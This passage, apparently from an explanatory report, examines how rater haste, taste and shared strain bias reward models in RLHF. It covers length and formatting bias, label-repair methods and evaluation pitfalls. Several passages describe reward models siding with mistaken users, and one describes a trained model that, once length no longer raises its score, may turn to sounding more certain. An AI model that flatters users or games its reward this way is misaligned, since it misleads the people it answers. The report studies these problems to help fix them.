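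Fein and colleagues' results for length were more mixed. For each math problem, they compared an incorrect answer with a short correct one and with a long correct one. An older model favored the long answers, while several newer ones penalized them, sometimes so heavily that they scored a short incorrect answer above a long correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to developers' efforts to remove length bias from the training data. If they are right, a reward model's preference for short answers is not a sign of careless raters.

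Three of the five models came from the same training process but started from different language models. They sided with a mistaken user 24%, 31% and 43% of the time. Differences in rater effort can't explain the spread between them, so the choice of starting model must account for some of the bias.

Random errors in the labels can make a reward model rely more on length. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped. (Wu also reports a rise to 0.39 with half the labels swapped, but that compares two different kinds of correlation.) This may be because length is easy to learn, so the model still picks it up when noise hides subtler signs of quality. If so, a length bias in the trained model doesn't prove that any rater chose by length.

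Raters' real preferences explain some of the rest. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people each compared 30 pairs of answers with and without formatting such as headings and bullet points. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while four of the five AI models tested chose it almost every time. Those models were acting as judges, not as reward models, and 57% of 60 choices is too close to half to show that the people preferred either version.

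Larger datasets show clearer patterns but not the reasons for them. On compar:IA, a French government site where people vote between two anonymous chatbot answers, *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) found that bold text and varied vocabulary were the features most consistently associated with winning. Bold text can help a careful reader find the important part of an answer, but it can also attract someone who isn't reading. The paper describing the site, *compar:IA* (2026), warns that some users may not read both answers carefully and may rely on length, tone or formatting, and that these effects are hard to separate from real preferences.

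*JudgmentBench* (2026) asked raters to compare outputs of different quality. Under one assumption about how length affects choices, about 66% of the raters' advantage over chance at picking the better output was associated with length. But better answers often need more words, so raters who checked everything could produce the same figure.

One experiment suggests that effort affects how well ratings reflect errors. Hosking and colleagues asked some raters to check answers for specific errors and others only to judge overall quality. The raters who checked for errors gave overall scores that tracked those errors more closely. People apparently give more weight to mistakes when they are asked to look for them. But the instructions may also have changed the raters' idea of a good answer, so the difference may not be due to effort alone.

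The most direct link between measured low effort and a worse model comes from a different task. *Cascading Biases* (Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar, 2022) recorded the time and keystrokes of 73 crowd workers as they wrote 1,225 multiple-choice questions about short passages. The researchers trained models on questions from the third of workers who looked most prone to shortcuts, then tested the models on everyone else's questions.

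| How the researchers picked the workers for training | Accuracy with those workers | Accuracy with the same number of examples from random workers |
|---|---|---|
| Little time spent | 84.3% | 87.4% |
| Little effort in the writing | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Much text copied from the passage | 83.8% | 86.9% |

The losses of about three points are believable but not large, since the random groups varied by one to two points. These workers also wrote the training examples, which gave them much more influence on the data than a rater has when choosing between two finished answers.

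None of these studies measures how much of a reward model's bias comes from raters' effort, their taste or the model's training. A supplier could get closer by doubling the time limit for a random half of its raters, as suggested earlier, having both halves judge the same pairs, and training a reward model on each half's labels. If the model trained on the hurried labels had a much stronger bias toward long answers, haste would explain the difference. Any length bias in the other model would have to come from the raters' taste, their lack of skill or the training itself.

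### Repairing labels after collection

A company with a finished dataset can try to remove bad labels, give some raters less weight, or change the training formula to allow for mistakes. These methods work reasonably well against guessing, but they can make surface-cue errors worse when applied without outside information.

Gao and colleagues dropped the pairs in which the two answers were close in quality. This helped when the errors were concentrated on close pairs or came from noisy scores, even though good settings typically discarded more than half of the data. It didn't help when flipped labels were spread evenly over all pairs, because the remaining data had the same error rate. They also measured closeness with the same reward model that defined the right answers, an advantage no company has.

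A company could instead use its own reward model to filter the labels, dropping those to which the model assigns a low probability. In the earlier example with half the raters careless, 60 of every 100 labels favor the long wrong answer. A reward model trained on these labels also scores that answer higher, so the filter would drop the 40 labels from careful raters who chose the short answer, and all the remaining labels would favor the wrong one.

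Filtering out whole raters has a similar weakness. In Cai and Li's simulation, dropping the least attentive users improved the trained model, but those users guessed at random. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent raters changed some majority harm labels, but they say it is still an open question whether this improves reward models.

Weighting keeps everyone's labels but trusts some more than others. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes a version of the preference formula with a reliability β for each rater:

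$$P(\text{rater } j \text{ picks } y_1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta_j (r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

β scales the gap that the rater perceives, as the effort level does in the skimming model described earlier, so labels from a rater whose β is near zero barely affect the rewards. If most raters choose by length, those who do so most consistently will get the highest β. This is the same problem that led the Dawid-Skene method to rank Cara last, and the remedy is again gold items.

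Noise-robust losses are training formulas that correct for an assumed rate of wrong labels. In an early example, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater answered at random. If a company knows that raters answer at random on 30% of comparisons, it can take an observed win rate of 76.7%, subtract the 15 points that come from luck and divide by 0.7 to get the true win rate of about 88%.

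The same correction makes the reward model worse when raters follow a surface cue such as length. Suppose half the raters always pick the long wrong answer, but the company assumes that half of the labels are coin flips. If the short correct answer wins 40% of comparisons, the correction changes its win rate to (0.40 − 0.25)/0.5, or 30%. The learned reward gap between the short and long answers goes from −0.4 to −0.8, which doubles the model's preference for the wrong answer.

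Newer methods let the error rate vary from one item to the next. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) uses such a method and estimates that 39% of the labels in Anthropic's dataset are noise. If all of that noise came from random guessing, raters would have guessed at random on 78% of the comparisons, and no model could match more than about 61% of the labels. But Wu's reward model matched about 67% of held-out labels from the same dataset. Either the estimate is too high, perhaps because it counts honest disagreement as noise, or many of the errors follow a pattern that a reward model can learn, such as a surface cue.

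*CleanRM* (2026) combines a large noisy dataset with a few clean labels. This is more promising for cue-driven errors because the clean labels add information that the careless raters didn't supply. The company has to balance the clean labels by length, as with gold items, and decide whose judgment counts as clean. *CleanRM* gives the example of raters who choose a different answer from the supposedly true one because they value emotional support, which may be honest disagreement.

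Other remedies target a particular cue, whatever its source. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and labelled the new version as rejected too. A reward model trained on many such pairs learns that jargon, for example, doesn't make a bad answer better. The training cut the models' average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The models had not favored lists or flattery more than people did, so the extra training made them favor both too little.

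Fein and colleagues corrected reward models without retraining them. They averaged a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while reading) separately for long and short correct answers, and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction that represents length. They then removed that component from the activations before the model calculated its score. The same procedure worked for expressions of uncertainty. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, fell only slightly after the length correction, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

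The method failed for the bias toward agreeing with users, because the models also stopped agreeing with users who were right. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting one bias can redirect training toward another. If writing more no longer raises a language model's score, the model might sound more certain instead. A company therefore needs to test for other biases after each correction, and it can correct only the ones it has thought to look for.

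### When all the raters lean the same way

Carelessness often has causes that raters share, such as a tight deadline or a long shift. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) examine what happens when working conditions shift many raters' judgments in the same direction. They focus mainly on distress, and hypothesize that raters under sustained strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional emotional support. The arithmetic of a shared shift applies equally well to tiredness or haste.

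If a share f of labels comes from raters in the altered state, and that state changes the chance of preferring an answer by δ, then

$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

where p₀ is the usual chance of preferring the answer and p̄ is the chance that the reward model learns from. The earlier example is an extreme case. Carelessness lowered the chance of choosing the short answer from 80% to zero, so δ is −0.8, and f = 0.375 brings p̄ down to exactly 50%.

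Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use milder numbers. If 20% of labels come from affected raters and the state adds 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53%, which the reward model learns as a gap of 0.12. Training the language model can enlarge this. Under ideal training with a penalty of strength λ for drifting from the starting model, the odds of producing the favored answer rise by a factor of

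$$e^{\Delta r/\lambda}$$

where Δr is the change in the reward gap. With λ = 0.1, a change of 0.12 multiplies the odds by about 3.3. Two answers that were equally likely before training would then appear in a ratio of about 77 to 23, because of a change of three percentage points in the labels.

Collecting more labels doesn't remove the shift, even if every rater works independently. Shared conditions also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. This makes the size of the shift harder to estimate but doesn't change it.

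All these values are illustrative. Nobody has measured how large such shifts are in real preference data, or whether they occur at all. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's evidence about strain comes mostly from content moderation, where people review violent or abusive material all day. They say direct evidence about preference ranking is limited. They propose looking for preferences that drift during a session or change after a run of distressing prompts. This would require rater identities and timestamps, which public datasets often lack.

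The usual agreement checks don't remove a shift that raters share. In the example with the long wrong answer, two careful raters agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²) and two careless raters always agree, so the careless pair looks better on these checks.

Testing the reward model can fail in the same way. Companies commonly hold back some comparisons to see how well a trained model predicts them, and those labels come from the same raters under the same conditions. With half the raters careless, a reward model that prefers the long wrong answer matches 60% of the held-out labels, while one that correctly prefers the short answer matches only 40%. The company would keep the worse model, and a larger test set would make it more confident in that choice. Wu's experiment avoided part of this problem because only the training labels got worse, whereas a company's careless raters would make the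 test labels worse too.

The test labels therefore need to come from another source. Fein and colleagues used questions with known answers, so their results didn't depend on any rater's diligence. This works for arithmetic but not for judging whether a reply is kind or useful. For those judgments, a company could give a different group of people plenty of time to compare the test pairs, though both groups might still prefer confident prose.

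A reward model's score also depends on which pairs it is tested on. *BiasReducer* (2026) built a test from public votes between chatbots, using only pairs in which one answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and at least as heavily formatted, but people preferred the shorter one. Someone who always chose the longer answer could not have cast any of these votes, though someone guessing at random could have. A reward model that has learned to favor length and formatting will do badly on this test, even if it does well on held-out labels from the raters it learned this from.
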